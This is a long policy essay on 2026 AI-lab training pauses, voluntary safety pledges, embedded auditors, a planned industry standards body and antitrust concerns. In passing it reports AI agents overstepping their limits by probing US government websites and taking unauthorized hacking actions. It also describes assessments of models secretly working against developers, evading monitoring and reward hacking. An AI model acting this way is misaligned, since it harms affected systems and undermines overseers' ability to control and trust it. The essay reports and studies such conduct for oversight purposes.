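For smaller emergencies, OpenAI now has a more exact rule. If its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule does not depend on what competitors are doing. It can stop a single experiment quickly, but it does not specify when the company should stop building stronger models.

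In late September OpenAI halted training again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways*, reports that it did so hours after disclosing incidents involving its agents and federal websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again. It gave no date and did not specify the safeguards. The same week, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI had little reason to think the government would make rivals stop.

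OpenAI then shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to September 28 and attributes it to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. OpenAI again did not name the person who made the decision, although Jain's explanation suggests that her team's results strongly influenced it.

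OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay to its product line was at most about two months. Shelving a model still costs a company more than postponing one, because some of the money it spent on training is wasted. Shelving is also unusually easy for outsiders to confirm, since customers can see that the model was never released.

### Anthropic's pause after the summer incidents

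Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the end of August. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks, it also stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. An environment is the simulated setting in which a model practises, such as a computer system with files and tools. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some high-risk environments remained closed until staff had reviewed them or installed better monitoring.

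*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this more broadly as a pause in training unreleased models. The narrower account is probably more accurate because it distinguishes the environments Anthropic closed from those it could keep using. For example, a model can keep improving at mathematics while its developers fix the environment where it practises breaking into computers.

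Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and to strengthen its sandboxes, the enclosed systems in which it tests models. It did not say who had decided on the pauses. Under its February policy, Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it concludes that it is leading the race, but it did not need to reach that conclusion to pause. Anthropic had previously argued that it did not immediately need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules, so the incidents seem to have persuaded it to do more than those rules required.

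Starting in April, the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet stated security criteria before returning to its old job. This is a better way to end a pause than setting a date, because it gives staff who want to return to their own projects a reason to finish the safety work. However, Anthropic wrote the criteria and decided when the teams had met them.

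Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. His criticism applies to both companies, because in August and September neither had promised in advance how long it would stop after an accident or arranged for an outsider to confirm the pause.

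Even so, the summer's events weaken Kaplan's argument. Two fierce competitors each gave up some training time without a formal agreement, and neither lost its place at the frontier. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, promised that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and wants policies like Anthropic's and OpenAI's to become mandatory. Like Kaplan, he sees a need for common rules, but he does not treat their absence as a reason to keep training.

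### METR's measurement of faster AI research

While Anthropic was reopening its training environments, METR was studying how quickly the company's models were improving. At Anthropic's invitation, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff between August 12 and October 29. On November 5, METR estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

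According to Tech Trenches, METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. On a simple reading of the central estimate, progress would have been 1.2 times the earlier pace without that help, and AI added the other 0.8. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. Tadepalli, whose model of research appeared in the previous section, instead argues that growth in research compute explains much of the acceleration. The two explanations are hard to separate because a lab needs more compute to run more AI researchers.

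The finding has other limits. It concerns well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can check, such as a program that must pass a set of tests. The Tech Trenches post complains that Anthropic's products became less reliable for one customer, its writer, during part of the same period. This is compatible with METR's result, since a model can get much better at tasks with clear answers and still misjudge what a user wants. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

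METR's work is the best outside check any of these promises has received. METR concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its risk report that August. The February policy relies heavily on such reports because Anthropic offered them partly in place of a firm duty to stop.

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which the company meets if it either observes such a speed-up or expects one. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

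Anthropic's 2023 approach would have required it to stop if it met a threshold without the matching safeguards ready. By November 2026, it no longer had any such automatic duty. It had released new versions of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, the day before the filing.

### Amodei's essay of November 30

Three weeks after the filing, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no security incident had caused the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

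The company is using the time to move technical staff into safety and security work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens had already moved and more than 100 others were still joining them, whereas La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* treats the larger transfer as complete. Either way, this is a big change for a company where Glass.ai could find only 119 full-time safety staff. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, which make the weights harder to steal.

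News reports sometimes confused the training delay with two other decisions. Anthropic had paused the general release of some new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its controls. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) conflates these measures, whereas Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the release pause from the six-week training delay. Unlike a pause in release, a delay to pre-training also prevents internal use, because the model does not exist yet.

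### Is six weeks substantial?

Amodei calls the delay substantial because US companies have short leads over one another and are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic leads its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week delay is nearly half of that lead. It is 12–23% of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers. By this measure the delay is substantial, at least if it sets the company back by the full six weeks.

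The delay will probably set Anthropic back by less than its full length. Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up some of the lost time, though by no means all of it. Labs test new training methods on small models before using them on a large one, so Anthropic could start in January with a better plan than it would have had in November. If this recovered a third of the delay, the company would lose four weeks. The chips reserved for the run can also do other work in the meantime.

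Anthropic has accepted longer delays than the one in November. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. But Anthropic had already trained Mythos by February and could study it during those four months. The November delay is shorter but comes at an earlier stage, so it can do more to slow the development of new capabilities.

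Faster AI research makes a fixed delay less effective. The table uses METR's range to show how long Anthropic would need to make the progress that used to take a year, with and without a single six-week delay, assuming it never made up the lost time.

| Speed of progress compared with before | Time needed | Time with a six-week delay | Speed after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 9.2 months | 10.6 months | 1.1 times |
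| 2 times | 6 months | 7.4 months | 1.6 times |
| 3 times | 4 months | 5.4 months | 2.2 times |

On METR's central estimate, Anthropic would still be moving about 60% faster than before, even with the delay. The delay therefore gives up substantial ground to competitors but gives safety research only a modest amount of time to catch up. To return to its earlier pace, Anthropic would have to wait six months for every six months of work.

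Investors do not seem to have seen the delay as a serious loss, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, WPXI reports. But the rise is poor evidence that investors liked the delay, because a share index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. Anthropic had also disclosed the decision in its October 26 securities filing, where it described a delay of more than a month as a risk to the business.

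Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside the company can check the dates, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original plan and the new one. This is mostly fair, but the securities filing makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the dates, since a false statement in it could bring legal trouble. Evaluators from METR and two other organisations work inside Anthropic with what it calls "employee-like access", and they could confirm when pre-training begins if Anthropic let them publish the date. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi doubts that their access is as full as promised, because the labs have trade secrets to protect.

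### Fourteen days or ninety

Under the 14-day wait, a new frontier model cannot be used to help build more capable ones, but it can be used immediately for alignment and security work. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment meant to slow recursive self-improvement, and compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. He wants Congress to require a longer wait of about 60–90 days after any lab trains a significantly more powerful model. A federal agency could extend that wait.

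If a lab trained a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would take up about 15% of the time before the next one arrived, and a wait of 60–90 days would take up between two thirds and nearly all of it. But researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so the lab would lose only the advantage of the new one. If the new model made research 10% faster than the old one did, the lab would lose about a day and a half of progress in a 14-day wait and nine days in a 90-day wait. If it made research 50% faster, the lab would lose 7 and 45 days. The wait therefore slows a lab most after a large jump in capability, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest.

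Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work during the 14 days. A researcher could, for example, use the new model to build a better way of detecting deception, then use the same method to train a more capable successor. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei names nobody to check which projects used the model, and that Anthropic has not promised to publish a log. Keeping a record of each job and opening it to the evaluators already on site would solve this with little effort.

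Amodei admits that the public should not rely on big technology companies to regulate themselves. He still considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or why the company would notice if it could not. Unlike the 2023 promise, this one includes no thresholds or tests for deciding when to act.

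Amodei, however, wants a law much closer to the promise Anthropic gave up. He suggests two ways for the government to slow frontier AI development, and prefers the one in which it would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to CyberScoop, he says this gives companies a reason to develop safer technology, which a simple limit on compute does not. An agency would set thresholds that every frontier lab would have to follow, so the rule would address Kaplan's objection to stopping alone, at least among American companies.

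## Joint pledges and the planned industry standards body

Until Congress passes a law that binds every frontier lab, the labs can try to get some of the same effect by making joint promises. Seven companies agreed to eight safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan an industry standards body. The joint promises have become more ambitious, but outsiders still have little power to check them. In the most thorough study of the 2023 commitments, the average company could show that it had done about half of what it promised. The planned body is modeled on the regulator of American stockbrokers, but it would start without the government supervision that supports that regulator.

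### The 2023 White House commitments

The Biden administration signed up seven companies to its voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in 2024. It set no penalties and assigned nobody to monitor the results. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions taken from the original text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might leak its model weights. They looked for evidence in documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, and the whole team settled the rest.

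| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Help people recognise AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and test results | 64% |
| Societal risks | Advance safety research and privacy, and protect children | 55% |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about dangers | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders try to make models misbehave | 35% |
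| Social problems | Use AI against problems such as climate change and cancer, and educate the public | 35% |
| Outside reports | Reward people who report flaws | 34% |
| Weight security | Protect unreleased weights from theft | 23% |

The average company scored 53% overall. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Membership may have encouraged better practices, but companies that already took safety seriously were more likely to join.

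Weight security was the weakest area. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because they counted Palantir as having no evidence for the first figure and full evidence for the second. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies showed no evidence. This is concerning because a thief who gets a model's weights can run it without the company's monitoring or filters.

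The high score for watermarking is misleading. Half the companies made no audio or images, and the study generally gave them the points anyway. A company could therefore receive four points without watermarking anything, as many as Apple earned on all 30 questions. The eight companies that did make audio or images still did well, averaging 84%.

A zero means the researchers found no published proof, and a company may have kept a promise without telling anyone. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and publishing details of how they guard their weights might help someone steal them. But a company can say it has an insider-threat programme without describing how it works, as Anthropic did.

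The scores can also be too generous. OpenAI received the point for advancing safety research in the year it dissolved the Superalignment team, because a yes-or-no question cannot measure how much research a company does. The study also cannot show whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but it would have done so anyway to sell them. The scores are therefore a better guide to what companies disclose than to how safe they are. Wang and colleagues sensibly recommend that future pledges state what would count as keeping them and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

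### The Seoul commitments and later pledges

In May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding pledge at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. If a company could not keep a model's risk below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

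Many signatories did not follow through. METR counted twelve published safety policies in December 2025, so at least four of the 16 signatories had none. Three other signatories, Amazon, xAI and Naver, had policies without conditions for halting development. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its duty to stop training is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text. However, the summit created no organisation to rule on whether a company had broken its word.

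The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index, for which outside experts review the evidence and assign letter grades. In both 2025 editions, no company earned better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems more capable than people. The institute published another edition in summer 2026. It also organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Low grades support its campaign, although the use of outside reviewers provides some protection against bias.

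Companies and public figures have continued to issue general statements, including a call in Paris in November 2026 and the principles that King Charles presented in December. Under those principles, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Few companies would object to this wording because it does not specify which harms are foreseeable or what each party would owe.

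### The White House accord of September 2026

The Trump administration's accord is more specific about how a company should organise its safety work. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump signed it on September 29 with Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

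The accord's four layers are internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company acts on them. The controls must monitor models in training and in use, and cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that their models do not break into other systems. Mascellino connects this point to the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

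Layers of checking work best when they fail independently. If the controls, the internal team and the auditor all rely on the same monitoring logs, all three will miss a problem that leaves no trace in those logs. The auditor therefore adds most when it can collect its own evidence, which the accord does not guarantee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, and sets no penalties.

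The accord also had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for their technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31 and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then.

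These dates are an improvement because a reporter can ask on January 1 whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the auditors may start work a month before the companies have minimum standards to audit, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Because the standards are internal, two companies could both comply while holding their models to very different requirements.

At the signing, Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". His interest may deter companies more than the text does, since those that build data centres and buy scarce chips need the government's goodwill. But this depends on what he wants, and he has resisted calls for new AI safety rules.

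### Employee-like access for outside assessors

OpenAI provided the first test of how the auditing layer might work. On September 12, before the accord, Altman had promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with the same kind of access as employees, as Anthropic had already pledged. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offered them "deep access" to its internal models and systems and described the work as supporting its commitments under the accord.

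The terms, which thezvi sets out, differ considerably among the four:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with six people |
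| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR can choose what to look for in the training run, and can see saved versions of the model and records of its behaviour. Apollo will investigate whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, and whether any model tried to do so during internal use. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will work on site and check how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task).

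Apollo also negotiated reasonable protection for its findings. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from a report, but not merely because a conclusion is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. The protection for information from interviews is weaker. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it about a problem only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. An employee's eyewitness account of a broken safety rule might therefore be left out of the report if there is no written record.

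The agreements give assessors less access than employees have. An ordinary OpenAI researcher can read internal messages and ask a colleague what happened, but thezvi reports that the assessors have no access to Slack, the company's messaging system, and can speak only to certain people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its account of the terms matches thezvi's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), other safety researchers say the programme falls far short of the promise.

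Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October, said that during his last week there he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. He has reason to resent OpenAI, but the published terms support his account.

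OpenAI replies that it has to balance access against security and confidentiality, and calls these agreements a first phase. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the central question. Security and confidentiality are fair reasons to keep an outsider away from the design of an unreleased chip, for example, but they don't justify leaving out that question.

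Assessors need time as well as access. The two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit who investigated the Hugging Face incident that summer had six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. Assessors who stay for months should do better, but they will face the same volume of records.

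OpenAI may well have satisfied the accord with these agreements, since the accord sets no minimum for what an auditor can see. A weak joint pledge can therefore make a stronger individual one easier to abandon, because a company that has promised full access can offer less and still truthfully say that it meets the standard everyone accepted.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A common standards body could prevent this by deciding what every auditor must see. Demis Hassabis proposed one in July 2026. In August he stopped running Google's AI work to spend more time on policy, though he remains chair of Google DeepMind. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was developing his idea with Anthropic and Google. They modeled the planned body on the Financial Industry Regulatory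 Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

The labs first wanted the federal government to supervise the body. A draft executive order would have arranged this, but it did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by late September the labs had decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive.

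*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes three tasks for the body: setting standards for testing models before release, setting standards for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. Certification could fill the largest gap in the White House accord, because a company could no longer choose a friendly auditor and write its terms. Certification would work only if the standards required more than paperwork, unlike those for certification under Responsible Care.

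By late September, nobody had set out what the authority could do to a lab that broke its rules. Its funding might also limit its independence. FINRA gets most of its income from the firms it oversees, and an AI body on that model would depend heavily on a few large companies. If three labs split the budget equally, one departure would remove a third of it. FINRA can be strict with a large member partly because that member cannot leave and stay in business. Without a similar rule, an AI lab that disliked a decision could resign.

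### How FINRA works under the SEC

Congress made FINRA possible in 1938 by letting associations of brokers regulate their own members under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. FINRA took its present form in 2007 and now oversees more than 3,000 firms. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong.

FINRA's staff examine firms' records and investigate complaints. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and it can bar an individual from the business. A broker who thinks a penalty is unfair can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA also writes rules, but most need the SEC's approval after public comment. If FINRA fails to do its job, the SEC can change its rules, restrict its activities or remove its officers.

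The SEC has had to use its authority. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of share prices on Nasdaq, a market then run by FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks they almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when competition might have reduced it to 12.5 cents. The wider gap was worth an extra $125 to dealers on 1,000 shares.

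The association had not stopped the practice. In 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to police its members, and the association agreed to spend another $100 million over five years on enforcement. It also separated its regulatory work from running the market. A purely private body might have ignored the economists, since the dealers it was supposed to discipline had great influence over it.

If the Standards Authority had launched under federal supervision, a dissatisfied lab or a worried member of the public could have appealed to someone outside the industry. Without that supervision, the founding companies will decide whether their own organisation is strict enough, and it will have no authority over labs that never join. Federal supervision can still fail. FINRA and the SEC both missed Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud, even though the SEC had received detailed warnings about him.

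Government supervision also makes severe penalties more legitimate. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business. An AI body that could shut down a lab would need similar review. If it lacked the power to shut down labs, its worst penalty might be withdrawing a certificate. Losing the certificate could still hurt a lab if customers, insurers or government buyers required one, much as nuclear insurers reinforce INPO's ratings.

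The companies chose this arrangement even though others supported government involvement. Twenty-one countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI on September 22, and the next day Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards. Stan also reports that Bill Gates thinks self-regulation is not enough. The labs can reasonably argue that a private body is better than waiting for Washington to act, and it could later hand its standards to a regulator. The danger is that politicians will use the private body as a reason to delay regulation.

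### Agreeing how fast to go

Testing standards would cover how a lab checks a model, but not how soon it may build a stronger one. More than 1,200 AI lab employees have signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement supporting coordination on the speed of development. That equals about a tenth of the 11,000 people Glass.ai counted at four leading labs, although some signatories may work elsewhere.

Employees could be valuable to any agreement on pace. They know when a training run starts, are hard to replace, and can refuse to work on something they consider reckless. But an employee who reports a breach may lose their job and valuable shares. The October dismissals at OpenAI, which the company attributed to mishandling of sensitive information during outside safety work, will have made some people more cautious. A pact that relied on staff to expose cheating would need to protect them.

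On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed a more definite form of coordination. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from Pachocki.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually appeared the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

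perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gave two tokens probabilities of ½ and ⅛ would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1. A limit would therefore be a minimum perplexity that labs could not go below until they had better safeguards.

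This measure is attractive because it gives a single number that a lab can calculate during pre-training, before the model has learned to use tools or carry out long projects. A lab could therefore stop a run before the model became useful enough to be dangerous. The measure also seems to track real changes in the pace of research. OpenAI published its record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, using its own code as the test text. METR calculated from these figures that loss, the logarithm of perplexity, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

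Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Two models can predict text equally well even if one has had far more reinforcement learning and is much better at writing software or breaking into computers.

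He also thinks labs could easily game it. For example, a lab could mix each of its model's predictions equally with a random guess. A token to which the model had given a 50% probability would then get about 25%, and perplexity would rise from 2 to about 4. The model's ranking of possible tokens would stay the same, and the lab could remove the random guesses after the test. An inspector with access to the model might catch such a crude trick, but labs could find subtler ones, such as leaving text that resembles the test out of the training data.

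Kaplan's third objection is that a perplexity limit would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, since a company that could not improve its pre-trained model would use its chips for that instead. This is a serious drawback, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning after the summer's incidents. A limit on pre-training could leave labs with models that predict text no better but have been trained much more on the activities that caused concern.

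His objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit, but it could still serve as an early warning, alongside tests of dangerous abilities and a count of the compute used in later training. The labs would have to agree on a common test text, have outsiders run the test, and measure perplexity per character instead of per token, because companies divide text into tokens differently. The exchange is still encouraging because two competitors have published comparable information about how quickly their models are improving.

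### Cartels and antitrust law

The Canadian lab Cohere has called the leading labs' coordination a "cartel", and its chief executive objects to a few American companies writing the rules. Competitors in a cartel agree to restrict what they sell so that they can charge more. An agreement to delay stronger models could have the same effect, even if everyone who signed it was sincerely worried about safety. The leading labs could keep selling their existing models while rules slowed anyone trying to catch up.

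Testing rules can also favour large companies. If certification costs $10 million, a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue pays 0.05% of it, while a lab with $200 million pays 5%. A standards body could reduce this advantage by exempting models below a stated level of danger, charging fees in proportion to revenue and giving smaller labs seats on its board. It should also publish its reasons for refusing a certificate. These measures would answer much of Cohere's complaint. They would not help a company that wants to finish a dangerous model it has nearly built, but being small should not exempt it.

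Jensen Huang of Nvidia also opposes the labs' efforts to coordinate. In June 2025 he had already accused Amodei of thinking that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and argued that developers who want AI to be safe should work in the open. Openness helps outsiders find flaws, but a company cannot recall weights it has published, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. Nvidia sells the chips that labs use for training, so it could lose customers if training were limited. Huang did sign the White House accord, which calls for companies to monitor their models but does not limit how fast they build them.

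American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. A society of professional engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. A court might take the same view of a pact among labs to delay training.

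Cooperation in the name of safety can also hide an agreement to do less. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers had agreed to share their research on the equipment, and the government alleged that they had also agreed not to install it before one another. They settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. AI labs could similarly use a joint standard to avoid competing on safety, or to discourage a company that wanted to do more. A standards body should therefore set minimum requirements and let members exceed them.

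Labs can pause individually and share test methods and incident reports without much legal risk. They can also ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it would challenge a particular plan, but the letter does not stop a competitor or customer from suing, and a successful plaintiff can collect three times its losses. A 2004 law protects some standards organisations from these triple damages, but not the companies that take part.

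The SEC's role is also a useful precedent. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a Texas securities dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange under antitrust law after the exchange ordered its members to cut their private lines to his firms without telling him why. No agency had the power to review that decision. In 1975 the court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust law, although they were plainly price-fixing, because Congress had given the SEC authority to supervise them. If Congress gave an agency the power to supervise the Standards Authority, that supervision might protect an agreement on pace in the same way.

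## Why some commitments held and others weakened

A broker that leaves FINRA can no longer trade for the public, so it has a strong reason to obey FINRA's rules. Few scientists or companies that made voluntary promises about dangerous technology have had as strong a reason to keep them. The table applies the five questions to the main cases.

| Commitment | Trigger | Duty | Who checks | Cost of a breach | How it can change | Outcome |
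|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | A result that could help start a chain reaction | Delay publication | Nobody | None | No procedure | Collapsed within weeks |
| Fission secrecy, 1940 | The same | Submit papers for review | A committee and journal editors | Trouble publishing | Committee decides | Held |
| Berg letter, 1974 | Two named types of experiment | Defer them | Colleagues | Colleagues' anger | International meeting | Held for seven months |
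| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Recombinant DNA work with NIH money | Match containment to risk | Universities and NIH | Loss of grants | NIH director, after public debate | Mostly held; one laboratory hid a breach |
| Bird flu pause, 2012 | Experiments to help H5N1 spread in mammals | Stop | Nobody | None | Researchers decide | Held for a year |
| Embryo editing statement, 2015 | Plan for a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Wait for safety and broad agreement | Nobody | None from scientists | No procedure | Broken by 2018 |
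| INPO, 1979 | Running a nuclear plant | Meet standards and admit inspectors | INPO | Peer pressure, insurance trouble, suspension | INPO, with the industry | Mostly held; two serious failures |
| Responsible Care (US), 1989 | Membership | Adopt listed practices | Companies; auditors from 2005 | Very little | Trade association | No drop in pollution; perhaps fewer accidents |
| Genome ethics share, 1990 | Each year's budget | Spend a fixed share | Congress | Breach of a law, from 1993 | New law | Money continued; critics lost their platform |
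| Health Effects Institute, 1980 | Each funding round | Pay, and stay out of the findings | Independent board and reviewers | Loss of credibility | Either side can cut funds | Stayed independent; budget under pressure |
| Tobacco research council, 1954 | None | Fund research on smoking | Nobody independent | None until lawsuits | Companies decide | Helped the companies create doubt |
| OpenAI compute pledge, 2023 | No schedule | Give 20% of secured compute | Nobody | None | No procedure | Team got far less; company total unknown |
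| White House commitments, 2023 | Varies | Eight promises | Nobody | None | No procedure | Average company could show about half |
| Anthropic scaling policy, 2023 | Dangerous capability | Add safeguards or pause | Anthropic | Embarrassment | Anthropic's board | Duty to stop dropped in 2026 |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | Dangerous capability | Add safeguards | OpenAI | Embarrassment | OpenAI | Slowed one model in August 2026 |
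| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risk above a company's own limit | Do not develop or deploy | Nobody | None | No procedure | At least 4 of 16 published no policy by late 2025 |
| White House accord, 2026 | Training and using AI models | Controls, auditor, board committee | Auditors that companies hire | None | No procedure | First deadline is December 31 |

Outside checking alone does not explain these results. Biologists kept the 1974 pause although nobody inspected their laboratories. Chemical companies hired auditors, but pollution at their plants fell no faster. The pauses that held without inspectors were short, and nobody stood to lose much money by waiting. The stricter arrangements that lasted longer usually gave an outsider control over something members needed. For example, NIH controlled grants, and nuclear insurers could refuse cover.

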